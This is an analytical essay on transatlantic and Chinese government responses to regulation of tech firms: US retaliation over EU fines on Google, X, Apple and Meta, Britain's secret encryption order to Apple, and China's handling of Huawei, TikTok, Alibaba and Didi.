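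The European Commission's decision against X was the first finding of non-compliance under the Digital Services Act (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). One breach involved the blue check mark, which once meant that Twitter had verified an account. Anyone can now buy it, and the Commission found that this exposes users to impersonation scams. None of the three breaches concerned the content of users' posts, although American officials treated the fine as an attack on free speech.

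### From protests to visa bans

The US response to the April 2025 fines was mild by later standards. A White House spokesperson called them "a novel form of economic extortion", but the administration announced no measure against them. In September, Trump personally condemned the fine on Google's advertising business as "discriminatory" (Tamsut, 2025, *European Commission fines Google in ad-tech antitrust case*) and threatened a Section 301 investigation the same day. He complained that Europe was "effectively taking money that would otherwise go to American Investments and Jobs" (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*).

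The fine on X was the smallest of the six but drew a stronger reaction than most. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it an attack on "all American tech platforms and the American people". By mid-December American officials had made clear they would not lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium unless the EU eased some of its digital rules. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, refused publicly and promised to protect Europe's "tech sovereignty", according to Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc's Tech Rules* (2025).

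USTR then published a list of European companies that might face fees or restrictions in America. It named SAP, Spotify, DHL, Mistral, the travel-booking firm Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini and the advertising group Publicis. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* cited an unnamed person who said a Section 301 investigation was already being prepared. USTR also warned that it would take "a similar approach" to other countries that copied the EU (quoted in full in CEPA's *USTR bares its claws on Euro tech rules*).

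Most of these companies sell services, which a tariff on goods would not cover. Charging them a fee would require a new collection system, because services such as consulting do not pass through customs. The United States also sells more services to Europe than it buys from Europe, so it has more to lose if both sides start charging such fees.

On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. Rubio accused them of leading efforts to make American platforms censor American opinions. Thierry Breton, the former commissioner, was the only one who had held public office in the EU. The others campaign against online hatred and disinformation: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German organisation HateAid. Ahmed was already a permanent resident,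 and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

In September, TechRepublic's *EU Delays Fining Google for Ad Tech Monopoly to Avoid Trump Backlash* had already mentioned reports that Washington was considering sanctions on officials who enforce the Digital Services Act. But Breton had left the Commission in September 2024, more than a year before it fined X, and the four campaigners had no power to fine anyone. The bans look better suited to frightening future regulators and their allies than to reversing any decision. They are also easy for the home government to impose, since they need no hearing and cost American importers nothing.

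Relations calmed somewhat in the spring of 2026. Greer said in April that his office was talking to the Commission about the Digital Markets Act "really for the first time ever", according to *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). The paper was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies. Euronews (2026) reported that Šefčovič returned from Washington the same month saying that the EU could offer a "digital dialogue" but no change to its laws.

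### The investigation announced in July 2026

The truce ended in July. *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reported on July 21 that 25 members of Congress had written to Trump. They asked for Section 301 investigations of the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, according to The Next Web's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. The Commission fined Google on July 23.

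Greer answered within hours. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), he said that dialogue "can only take place during a ceasefire" and that the Commission's recent decisions put the trade deal at risk. Trump then announced an investigation on 24 July and predicted "a substantial TARIFF". Superville and Binkley reported that a Google spokesperson, José Castañeda, thanked the administration for its "engagement".

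Some of Trump's figures need correcting. In a post reproduced in the Washington Examiner's *Trump launches trade investigation into EU after $1 billion fine on Google*, he put Google's European fines at over $18 billion and Apple's at $15 billion. Reuters puts Google's total at €10.38 billion (about $12 billion) over nearly two decades, in a count carried in Euronext's *Google hit 1 billion EU fine first under landmark rules*. The Apple figure is presumably the back taxes that the Commission ordered the company to pay Ireland in 2016, which were not a fine and did not go to Brussels.

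Greer said that the EU's fines on Google exceed 2% of the EU's budget, more than many member states contribute. The figure roughly fits if one compares the fines of September 2025 and July 2026, which total €3.84 billion, with a yearly budget of about €190 billion. Fines benefit European taxpayers by reducing what member states have to pay in, but the EU cannot spend the money from a contested fine until the appeals are over.

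USTR had not formally opened the investigation by 27 July, according to TrendForce's *Google fined €890 million by the EU* (2026). The investigation was still missing from the Congressional Research Service's list in early November. The delay may be deliberate, because Washington can use an unopened case in negotiations for as long as it likes.

The 15% tariff on EU goods that USTR proposed in November 2026 comes from the separate case on manufacturing capacity and is not a penalty for fining Google. USTR (2026) opened that case on 11 March, four months before the fine.

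### Do the laws single out American companies?

The Commission has designated seven gatekeepers: Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. *Making Enforcement Negotiable?* (Küsters 2026), a study for the Istituto Affari Internazionali in Rome, counts six of them as American. That count includes Booking, whose hotel website has its head office in Amsterdam but whose parent company is in Connecticut. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is Chinese.

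The criteria do not mention nationality. A company normally qualifies if it has at least €7.5 billion of yearly turnover in the EU or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs one of the listed kinds of service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The list includes search engines, app stores and social networks but not music streaming, so Spotify does not qualify even when its market value is high enough.

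In their report for ITIF, Broadbent, Balbontin and colleagues call the Digital Markets Act a "discriminatory, extractive regulatory regime" aimed at America's biggest technology companies. They think this gives Washington a strong case under Section 301, but they prefer a negotiated settlement, with retaliation as a last resort. When Trump announced a Section 301 investigation six weeks later, Balbontin welcomed it in ITIF's *Trump admin is right to use Section 301 to counter the EU* (2026).

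The critics' best evidence about motive comes from Andreas Schwab, the German who led the European Parliament's work on the law. He told the Financial Times in 2021 that the law should concentrate on the five or six biggest companies, and he did not want to add a European one "just to please" President Biden. Schwab clearly knew that the law would mainly affect American companies. But he was arguing for starting with the largest firms, and someone could support that rule regardless of where the firms are based.

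The Commission defends its fines by saying that it judges companies on their conduct, regardless of their nationality. After the September 2025 fine, Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, promised to apply the rules "firmly and fairly, without fear or favour" (quoted in *Google AdTech case highlights growing politicisation of competition enforcement*, an article by the London law firm Macfarlanes). In May 2025 Ireland's data protection authority also fined a Chinese company, TikTok, €530 million under EU privacy law, slightly more than the Commission had just fined Apple.

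The fines themselves add little to the charge of discrimination. The Commission has fined three gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, all of them American. If it had picked three of the seven out of a hat, the chance of getting only American ones would have been

6/7 × 5/6 × 4/7 ÷ 5/7 = 4/7, or about 57%.

The argument is therefore about how the EU drew up the list. The complaint has some force here, because European legislators chose criteria that they knew would catch mostly American companies. But those companies also run most of the services on which European businesses depend, and some of the businesses that gain from the rules are American. Yelp, which publishes local reviews, has complained for years about how Google ranks its own results, and Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, has fought Apple and Google over their app stores.

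The charge of bias against American firms is weaker still for the Digital Services Act. Its strictest rules cover very large platforms from several countries, including the German fashion retailer Zalando and the Chinese marketplace AliExpress. On the day it fined X, the Commission closed a similar case about TikTok's advertising archive because TikTok had promised to fix the archive. X could have offered the same, which weakens any American complaint that the Commission favoured a Chinese company.

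### Did the threats change any decisions?

American pressure seems to have delayed at least two of the decisions. The best-documented and shortest delay was to the fine on Google's advertising business. The Commission had told Google that it planned to announce the fine on 1 September 2025. Crofts, Vasant and Hirst (2025) reported in *Google's adtech fine pulled at last minute over EU-US trade tensions* that the Commission suspended the decision hours before the announcement, after Šefčovič opposed the timing.

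His reasons mainly concerned trade. Washington had agreed to cut its tariff on European cars from 27.5% to 15%, and some officials feared that a fine would delay the cut or harm talks about exemptions for wine and spirits. Ribera's staff had wanted to go ahead. The Commission announced the fine on 5 September, four days later than planned.

The Google decisions of July 2026 were probably delayed much longer. According to German press reports summarised in heise online's *Halt of Google fine?*, the Commission had planned to announce a large fine in March, but its president, Ursula von der Leyen, personally suspended it. A later Austrian report, relayed in PPC Land's *EU set to hit Google with record DMA fine before summer recess*, said the reason was to avoid antagonising Trump further. These accounts rest on unnamed sources, but 34 organisations found them credible enough to protest in an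 open letter, and the European Parliament called on the Commission to finish its cases without political considerations.

The official timetable fits those reports. Under the law, the Commission should try to finish such cases within 12 months. It opened the Apple, Meta and Google cases together on 25 March 2024 and decided the Apple and Meta cases after 13 months. Meyer (2025) reported in *Europe refuses to delay Meta and Apple antitrust decisions* that the Commission had refused to postpone those two decisions when Meta threatened to appeal to Trump. The Google cases took 28 months. Negotiation may account for part of that time, since Google had begun testing changes to its search results and had already altered its app store terms.

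It is harder to tell whether the threats also made the fines smaller. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Apple's fine was about 0.15% of its previous year's turnover and Meta's about 0.14%, or roughly half a day's sales for each. The two Google fines of July 2026 together came to about 0.25%. In *Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025), the digital-rights network EDRi doubted that such amounts would change anyone's behaviour. But these were the first fines under a new law, and regulators often start with small ones.

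The advertising fine was the second largest the Commission had ever imposed for an antitrust offence, and the Commission reportedly raised it by 60% because Google had offended before, so it does not look like a concession. Accounts of the remedy differ. In 2023 the Commission had said that only a sale of part of the business would solve the problem, and *Google hit with $3.5 billion fine from European Union*, a news report in Value the Markets, describes the 2025 decision as a retreat from that position. Macfarlanes, however, points out that the Commission repeated its preference for a sale while giving Google 60 days to propose something else. Google then proposed changes to its products without a sale.

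In April 2025 The New York Times reported that European regulators were discussing fining X more than $1 billion. The European Commission eventually fined X about $140 million, but only for transparency breaches, and was still investigating how the platform handles illegal content.

Küsters looked for a wider effect by counting documents in a public database on the Digital Markets Act. After Trump's inauguration, the Commission produced 18% more documents a month, but formal decisions fell 37%, from 1.34 to 0.85 a month. Records of workshops with outside groups fell from twelve to four. These changes may mean the Commission replaced binding decisions with discussion.

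However, the numbers are small. At those rates, there were about 14 decisions in the ten and a half months before the inauguration and 14 in the sixteen and a half months after it. Many early decisions under a new law are also routine ones about which companies and services it covers. Küsters accepts that the database is selective and that the figures do not prove political interference. Every fine under the Digital Markets Act also came after Trump returned to office.

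EU law limits how far the Commission can yield to American pressure. It may choose which cases to take first, but Küsters argues that it may not protect trade talks by sparing a company that has broken the law. An affected party could ask the EU courts to annul such a decision as a misuse of powers, though it would need strong proof of the motive. The threats have not stopped any decision that the Commission is known to have prepared. They may have discouraged it from opening some investigations, but nobody outside the Commission can count these.

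### The same business in an American court

Google's advertising business is the clearest example of how the US government can restrain a company and shield it at the same time. When someone opens a news website, the site's software offers the advertising space to an exchange, which runs an auction in a fraction of a second. Advertisers' software places the bids. Google owns a leading product at each stage: DoubleClick for Publishers for websites, an exchange called AdX, and buying tools for advertisers.

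The Commission found that Google used its ad server, DoubleClick, and its ad-buying tools to favour its own exchange, AdX. DoubleClick gave AdX the value of the best rival bid, which AdX could then beat, and Google's main buying tool placed most of its bids on AdX. This may have shut out competing exchanges and allowed Google to charge higher commissions.

An American court had already reached a similar conclusion. On 17 April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in a Justice Department case that Google held illegal monopolies in publishers' software and in exchanges, and had unlawfully tied the two. The Commission also found Google dominant in buying tools, while Brinkema rejected the department's claim about a market for advertisers' networks. But the cases overlap enough that Ribera cited the American one in her own defence.

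The Justice Department was due to file its final proposals in the American case on 5 September, the day Europe fined Google and Trump protested. It wanted Brinkema to make Google sell AdX and, in stages, DoubleClick for Publishers. That request is better evidence of what the administration wanted than any court order, because a judge writes the order. A forced sale would have changed Google far more than a fine worth less than four days of its parent company's revenue. At the closing arguments in November, Brinkema expressed concern about how long a sale would take, given that Google would appeal.

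The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Gail Slater, had also emailed Brussels a few days earlier to ask it to delay its fine. According to Crofts and colleagues, she did not dispute the European case but wanted to keep the advertising cases out of the trade talks. Trump did nearly the opposite when he threatened tariffs over the fine.

The federal government has brought three other large monopoly cases against companies that the Commission fined in this period.

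| Case | Begun under | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google, search | Trump, 2020 | Google lost in 2024; in September 2025 the court restricted its contracts and ordered it to share data, but refused to make it sell the Chrome browser; both sides appealed |
| Google, advertising | Biden, 2023 | Google lost in April 2025; the government asked for the sale of AdX and, in stages, DoubleClick for Publishers |
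| Meta | Trump, 2020 | Meta won in November 2025; the government appealed |
| Apple, smartphones | Biden, 2024 | In June 2025 the court refused Apple's request to dismiss the case |

In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had protected its monopoly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. He banned exclusive contracts but let Google keep paying for default placement. Two days later, at a White House dinner, Trump congratulated Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on the outcome and blamed the lawsuit on Biden, although Trump's first administration had filed it.

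Mehta also ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of the data behind its search engine, as the Justice Department had asked. In 2026 the Commission pursued a similar measure under the Digital Markets Act, and Greer denounced its action on Google's search and Android services as "de facto forced technology transfer and intellectual property theft". The American and European schemes differ in scope and safeguards, but both involve sharing Google's search data with rivals, and it is hard to see why only the European one would be theft.

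Meta, by contrast, won its case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, wanted to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled on 18 November 2025 that the agency had failed to prove that Meta holds a monopoly today, because people use TikTok and YouTube for much the same purposes. The case had little in common with the European fine, which concerned users' control over their data.

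Private lawsuits have produced closer parallels. A week after the Commission fined Apple over steering, a federal judge in California found the company in contempt for evading her earlier order on the same practice, in a case brought by Epic Games. In another Epic case, an American jury had found Google's app store practices illegal in 2023. American courts had therefore already ruled against much of the conduct behind three of the six European fines.

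Part of the contradiction arises because antitrust lawyers bring cases that take years and pass from one administration to the next, while the White House and USTR handle trade. But Trump could have told the Justice Department to drop its demand for a sale, and the department kept asking for one. Another possible explanation is where the money goes. American civil monopoly cases normally end with an order to change the business rather than a fine, while European fines transfer money from American companies to foreign governments. Trump complained mostly about the money, but Greer's objection to data sharing suggests that the administration also cares about who regulates these companies.

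### Earlier presidents also objected

In 2001 the Commission blocked a merger between two American engineering companies, General Electric and Honeywell, although the Justice Department had been willing to accept it. President George W. Bush had voiced concern about the European investigation before the decision.

The Microsoft case resembles Google's more closely. The Justice Department sued Microsoft in 1998, proved that it had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, and settled with it in 2001 under Bush. The Commission pursued related conduct, fined Microsoft €497 million in 2004 and ordered it to share technical information with rivals. When an EU court upheld that decision in September 2007, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Thomas Barnett, warned that it might harm consumers by "chilling innovation". Neelie Kroes, then the competition commissioner, called it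 totally unacceptable for an American official to criticise a European court. Here too Washington had restrained a company at home and then defended it abroad, though Barnett disputed the legal standard and made no threats.

In a 2015 interview, President Barack Obama suggested that European investigations of Google and Facebook partly served to protect European companies that could not compete. The next year the European Commission ordered Apple to pay Ireland €14.3 billion in back taxes and interest because it considered Ireland's favourable treatment of the company an illegal subsidy. A few days earlier, the US Treasury had published a paper attacking the Commission's approach and warning that American taxpayers might bear part of the cost, because companies can set foreign taxes against what they owe at home.

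Senators from both parties had already urged the Treasury to consider Section 891, which allows taxes on foreign companies to be doubled and also appears in Trump's 2025 memorandum. The Treasury did not use it. The Trump administration tried to join the court case on Apple's side, but the EU's General Court refused because it found that the United States did not have a sufficient interest in the outcome. Apple won in that court in 2020 and lost on appeal in 2024.

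In December 2021, before the Digital Markets Act became law, the Biden administration's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, expressed concern that it and the Digital Services Act would disproportionately affect American companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a fellow Democrat who wanted tougher rules for those companies at home, rebuked her for lobbying on their behalf.

American governments of both parties have long used speeches, policy papers and court filings to defend technology companies against European competition and tax decisions, sometimes after suing the same companies. Trump added threats of tariffs on unrelated European exports and barred a former commissioner from the country.

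## Britain's order to Apple on encrypted data

Washington also defended Apple in a dispute over encryption rather than taxes or fines. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered the company to maintain a way to read data that customers had encrypted on iCloud, its online storage service. American officials objected that the order endangered Americans' privacy and security. They applied pressure through the two countries' cooperation on intelligence and criminal evidence, without threatening tariffs as they had over digital taxes. Britain reportedly dropped the order that August, then issued a narrower one in September.

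### What Britain asked for

The order was a technical capability notice, which the home secretary can issue under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Britain's main surveillance law. In *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order*, Schneier (2026) quotes a description of these notices as secret orders to change a service so that investigators can use their powers on it. A notice can require a company to remove encryption the company itself applied. A judge must approve each notice, and the company may not reveal that it exists.

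The notice ensures that Apple can comply with a warrant, but does not itself give the authorities anyone's data. The police or the intelligence services still need a warrant for a particular target, and an analysis in Computer Weekly concluded that the notice gives them no power of bulk surveillance.

Apple encrypts iCloud data but normally keeps the keys in its own data centres, so it can unlock a customer's backup for the police. In December 2022 it introduced an option called Advanced Data Protection, which applies end-to-end encryption to most data and leaves the keys only on the customer's devices. Neither Apple nor a hacker who breaks into its servers can read that data. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the option covers device backups, photos, notes and stored files, but not email, contacts or calendars. Apple cannot recover the protected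 data for customers who lose their devices, passcodes and recovery keys.

The option is off by default. Wyden (2025), a Democratic senator from Oregon who has led the American campaign against the order, thought that probably only a very small percentage of Apple's customers used it. Those users presumably include some criminals, along with journalists and officials who have good reason to fear hackers.

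The first order reportedly covered all iCloud customers worldwide. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* describes a court filing that refers to the data of iCloud customers anywhere in the world. The filing agrees with the original press reports, but it is not quite an official admission, because the court had told the two sides to argue from "assumed facts" so that it could hear the case in public.

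A British order can reach so far because the Act applies to foreign companies that serve people in Britain, and a notice can require them to act abroad. British investigators also want evidence about suspects in other countries. Apple uses much the same encryption design almost everywhere, so a method of opening a British customer's backup could probably open an American's.

### Apple withdraws the feature and Congress objects

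The Washington Post revealed the order in early February 2025. On 21 February Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain and said that existing users would eventually have to turn it off. It gave no reason because the law forbade it to. Apple also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance.

Apple withdrew the feature only in Britain, but the order also covered users in other countries. According to a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2025), the withdrawal would not end the demand for access to those users' data, although American complaints might.

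Those complaints came from both parties. On 13 February Senator Ron Wyden and Andy Biggs, a Republican congressman from Arizona, urged Tulsi Gabbard, the new Director of National Intelligence, to reconsider intelligence-sharing with Britain unless it reversed course. The press release from Wyden's office, *Wyden and Biggs Urge New Intel Chief Gabbard to Protect Americans’ Communications*, cites a British parliamentary committee's finding that the "weight of advantage" in the partnership with America's National Security Agency is "overwhelmingly" on Britain's side. A break would therefore have hurt Britain more, but it would also have hurt the United States, and it would have been a drastic response to an order about backups.

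Gabbard did not repeat the threat, but in a letter of 25 February (ODNI, 2025) she called a back door into Americans' encrypted data a "clear and egregious violation" of their privacy and civil liberties, and warned that hostile governments could exploit it. She had learned of the order from the press, and she asked her lawyers whether it was compatible with the data-access agreement between the United States and Britain. Trump compared the British demand to "something that you hear about with China" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

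The letter mentions neither Apple's sales nor its share price. Apple had a commercial interest in the outcome because it advertises its products as private, but American officials could defend the company without arguing that its profits mattered.

### The data-access agreement

Britain had a lot to lose if the agreement ended. American law generally forbids American companies from giving the contents of a customer's messages directly to a foreign government. Before the agreement took effect, British police had to ask the US government for help and wait for an American court order, which could take many months. The two countries signed the agreement in October 2019 under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, and brought it into force three years later.

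The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom* sets out how British authorities can get data from American companies. A British authority first obtains an order under British law for evidence of a serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The order must identify a specific person, account or device. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, certifies that the order is lawful and sends it directly to the company, which sends back the data. If the company thinks Britain is misusing the agreement, it can complain to the Home Office and then to the US Justice Department, which can declare that the agreement does not apply.

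Under the agreement, British orders may not intentionally target anyone in the United States, or American citizens and permanent residents living anywhere else. American orders may not target people in Britain, but they may target British citizens elsewhere, such as a Briton in Paris.

The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Agreement* says Britain wanted the agreement because terrorists and criminals increasingly use global communications services, which makes data from those services vital evidence. The largest of these services are American, so Britain needs the agreement more than the United States does.

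The order to Apple probably did not break the agreement. Under the American statute, published by GovInfo, such an agreement may not "create any obligation that providers be capable of decrypting data". But Apple's obligation came from Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, and the agreement leaves each country's other legal powers in place. The Biden administration's Justice Department took this view in November 2024, when it certified to Congress that British law protected privacy well enough for the agreement to be renewed. According to the report in Stars and Stripes, officials already knew that the order was coming and did not mention it.

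Two California Democrats, Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Zoe Lofgren, complained that this reasoning "splits the finest of hairs". They are right about the law's purpose, if not its wording. Congress did not want the agreement to force companies to break encryption, and British investigators would have used the agreement to collect data that Apple could decrypt only because of the order. Jamie Raskin, another Democrat, argued at a House hearing in June 2025 that the back door was worthwhile to Britain only because of the data it could obtain through the agreement.

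The United States could end the agreement on 30 days' notice without proving a breach. At the same hearing, Biggs proposed doing so and then negotiating better terms, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Ending the agreement was a more usable threat than cutting off intelligence because it was lawful and quick, and it would have hurt the Home Office, the department that had issued the order.

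### Britain gives way, then tries again

By July British officials were looking for a way out of the dispute. The Financial Times quoted one who said that Vice President JD Vance was "very annoyed" and that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". The quotation appears in a later tribunal judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026). *UK Backs Down on Demand for Access to Apple Users’ Data* (Downs, 2025) quotes another Financial Times report that Vance intervened to make sure Britain withdrew the order.

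On 19 August Gabbard announced on X that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door to "the protected encrypted data of American citizens". She did not say that Britain had broken the data-access agreement. The Home Office would not confirm that the order existed, but it stressed its long-standing work with the United States against terrorism and child sexual abuse, as SiliconANGLE's *US spy chief says UK has dropped backdoor order for Apple* (2025) reported.

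Gabbard's wording left room for another order, and the Financial Times reported on 1 October that Britain had issued one in September, this time covering only British users. Two senior British figures told the newspaper that the United States was no longer pressing for withdrawal. The tribunal dismissed Apple's original case that month because circumstances had changed. Privacy International and Liberty, two British campaign groups, continued their own case against the law behind the notices, as Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* sets out. Apple filed a new case in July 2026.

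On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that even this admission would help hostile actors, but the judges disagreed because so much was already public, including press reports that seemed to come from official briefings. Lawyers for the campaign groups told the tribunal that the secrecy had become "farcical" after American politicians discussed the original order openly, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*. Apple welcomed the ruling in a statement quoted in Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026).

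The contents of the notice remain secret. The tribunal expects to consider in the first half of 2027 whether the notice is lawful. Apple argues that the Act may not give the government power to regulate the security features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with the right to privacy more than necessary. In late November, new users in Britain still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection. Existing users could keep it for the time being because Apple had not set a deadline for turning it off.

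### The argument over access

The British government made its fullest public case for the notice after the November ruling, in a statement that Martin quotes. The government saw no reason to treat online storage differently from a suspect's home, parcels or car, which a judge can authorise the police to search. It said that Apple had helped investigators for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". It also argued that terrorists and child abusers should not be beyond the reach of the law because of a decision made "in the boardrooms of technology companies".

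The argument for access has considerable merit. A photo library may be the main evidence in a child-abuse case, and a phone backup may contain messages that the police could not intercept when the suspect sent them. British ministers, unlike Apple, answer to voters for these investigations. The FBI has similar complaints about encryption. Two people told The Washington Post that the bureau had sought a back door in the United States without success, and would have had a stronger legal case if Apple had already built one for Britain. The American government was therefore less united behind Apple than it appears from Gabbard's letter.

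Critics reply that a search warrant opens one house, while a system for unlocking every customer's data gives criminals and foreign spies a single target. A recent example is the Salt Typhoon hacking campaign, in which China broke into American phone networks and tapped the calls of Trump and Vance. American security officials then advised people to use encrypted services. Susan Landau, a professor of cybersecurity at Tufts University, told the June hearing that Britain had declined to join the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand in recommending strong encryption for communications networks.

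EFF (2025), an American digital-rights group, argues that limiting the order to British users does not answer this objection. If Apple built a tool to unlock British backups, hackers could try to steal it, and other governments could demand the same. As far as outsiders know, Apple has built no such tool. British customers who cannot turn on the stronger option still have the standard protection that most iCloud users have anyway, so the order hurts those who wanted something better. The government's statement gave no figure for the investigations it expects to gain in return, so it is hard to judge whether the exchange is worthwhile.

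### How far the protection went

American pressure apparently worked for American citizens in the United States, who can still use the feature. So can people in Germany or Brazil, whose governments played no visible part in the dispute. Apple benefited less, since it still cannot offer one of its main security features to new customers in Britain and is back in the same tribunal with a second lawsuit. The US government shielded the company from the first order but seems not to have intervened over the second.

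Even the protection for Americans may have gaps. Reports differ on whether the second order covers British citizens, British users or Apple's customers in Britain. An American living in London is not a British citizen but may well be a customer there. An American's messages to a friend in Manchester can also end up in the friend's backup.

Support from both parties probably strengthened the American position, because Britain could not expect the next Congress to be more sympathetic. But it does not explain the result by itself, since both parties had also opposed digital services taxes for years and Britain kept its tax. Giving up access to Americans' data was a much smaller concession than giving up the tax would have been. Britain already could not use the data-access agreement to target Americans, and the second order let the Home Office keep pursuing access to the data of the people it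 was most likely to investigate.

The consensus in Congress also had little effect until the press revealed the order, since the Biden administration had known about it and still renewed the agreement. Members of Congress then wrote letters and held a hearing, but the Trump administration ran the negotiations and could decide when to stop. In September 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, complained to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general about its new case but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. Their letter, published by Wyden's office (2026), called it "wholly inappropriate" for a foreign government to decide which branch of the American government could be told.

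## China's defence of Huawei and TikTok, and its crackdown on Alibaba and Didi

From 2018 the United States put pressure on Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, by seeking the extradition of an executive and cutting the company off from advanced chips. It also tried to force the sale of the video app TikTok. Beijing resisted in both cases, and jailed two Canadians for Huawei's sake. Yet in the same years, without any foreign government asking it to, Beijing halted what would have been the world's largest share sale, fined the online retailer Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan and forced the ride-hailing company Didi off the New York Stock Exchange.

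### Meng Wanzhou and the two Canadians

On 1 December 2018 Canadian police at Vancouver airport arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and the daughter of its founder, Ren Zhengfei. American prosecutors sought her extradition, alleging that she had misled HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran and so put the bank at risk of breaking American sanctions.

Nine days later China detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat who worked for the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, and Michael Spavor, a Canadian who organised trips to North Korea. It later charged both with spying. In March 2019 it stopped two large Canadian companies from selling it canola, an oilseed, saying it had found pests in their shipments.

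Officially, the arrests were unrelated, but in January 2019 China's ambassador to Canada responded to complaints about the detentions by writing of "China's self-defence". In June 2020 a foreign ministry spokesman suggested that ending the extradition case could help resolve the Canadians' situation.

On 24 September 2021 Meng made a deal with American prosecutors. She admitted making untrue statements to the bank but did not plead guilty, and she flew home the same day. Within hours China freed Kovrig and Spavor, who had been in custody for more than 1,000 days, and said it had released them on medical grounds. The White House also denied that there had been an exchange.

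The timing of the detentions and releases, together with the spokesman's remark, makes the denials very hard to believe. It is less clear how much the detentions achieved. Canada let the extradition case run for nearly three years, and American prosecutors got an admission they could use against Huawei, which they continued to prosecute. Still, Meng went home without a trial. She is now one of Huawei's rotating chairs and presented its 2025 results in that role, according to Capacity's *Huawei ramps up R&D to sustain infrastructure push* (2026).

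China pressured Canada, which had arrested Meng under its extradition treaty with the United States. Canada could not drop the American charges, but its justice minister could have refused to extradite her. Jailing Americans during trade talks with Washington would presumably have been much riskier for China. Detaining Kovrig and Spavor for almost three years did more serious harm to uninvolved people than American tariffs, which cost exporters some sales.

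### The chip restrictions

According to Huawei's *Annual Report 2024*, the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List on 16 May 2019 and tightened the restrictions in August 2020. The listing means that anyone supplying Huawei with American goods, software or technology needs a licence. The 2020 change extended this requirement to more items made abroad with American technology, so a chip factory in Taiwan that used American equipment could no longer make Huawei's own phone processors without Washington's permission.

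Huawei's revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, and its sales of phones and other consumer products halved, according to Huawei's *2021 Annual Report*. Revenue fell partly because Huawei had sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand. It has since recovered to 881 billion yuan.

Beijing had no good way to reverse the restrictions. It announced a blacklist of "unreliable" foreign companies two weeks after the Entity List decision, and in 2021 it passed a law against foreign sanctions. But it blacklisted no companies until 2023, when it listed two American arms makers over sales to Taiwan. Punishing the chip suppliers that had dropped Huawei would have hurt the many other Chinese companies that still bought from them.

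China had more leverage over countries that merely kept Huawei out of their mobile networks. Sweden did so in October 2020, and China warned that Swedish companies could suffer. The next year, the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson won about 2% of a big 5G contract from the state-owned operator China Mobile, down from about 11% the year before. Ericsson's chief executive had already lobbied the Swedish government on behalf of Huawei, its main competitor, but Sweden kept the ban.

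### Did the companies under sanctions get more state money?

Huawei describes itself in its *Annual Report 2020* as wholly owned by its employees, with no government agency among its shareholders. It does receive government grants, mostly tied to research projects:

- 2020: 2.8 billion yuan, or 0.3% of revenue
- 2021: 2.6 billion yuan, or 0.4%
- 2023: 7.3 billion yuan, or 1.0%
- 2024: 5.7 billion yuan, or 0.7%

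These figures come from the annual reports for 2021 and 2024. Culpium's *Huawei's R&D Campaign in Two Charts*, an opinion article, notes that the annual total rose almost seven-fold in a decade. So the grants grew considerably after the sanctions, though not immediately, and they remained small compared with the 180 billion yuan Huawei spent on research in 2024. The delay may be partly an accounting effect, because Huawei counts a grant for future research as income only when it does the research.

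Grants are probably not the main form of state support for Huawei. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal estimated that the company had received about $46 billion in loans and similar help, and $25 billion in tax cuts. Huawei disputed the estimate. Most of that support came before the sanctions. The state may also have supported Huawei through the sale of Honor in November 2020, since the buyers included a company owned by the city of Shenzhen. Huawei recorded gains of 57 billion yuan from selling businesses in 2021 and 56 billion in 2023, and most of the 2023 gain came from the Honor deal. The accounts do not show whether the buyers paid more than Honor was worth.

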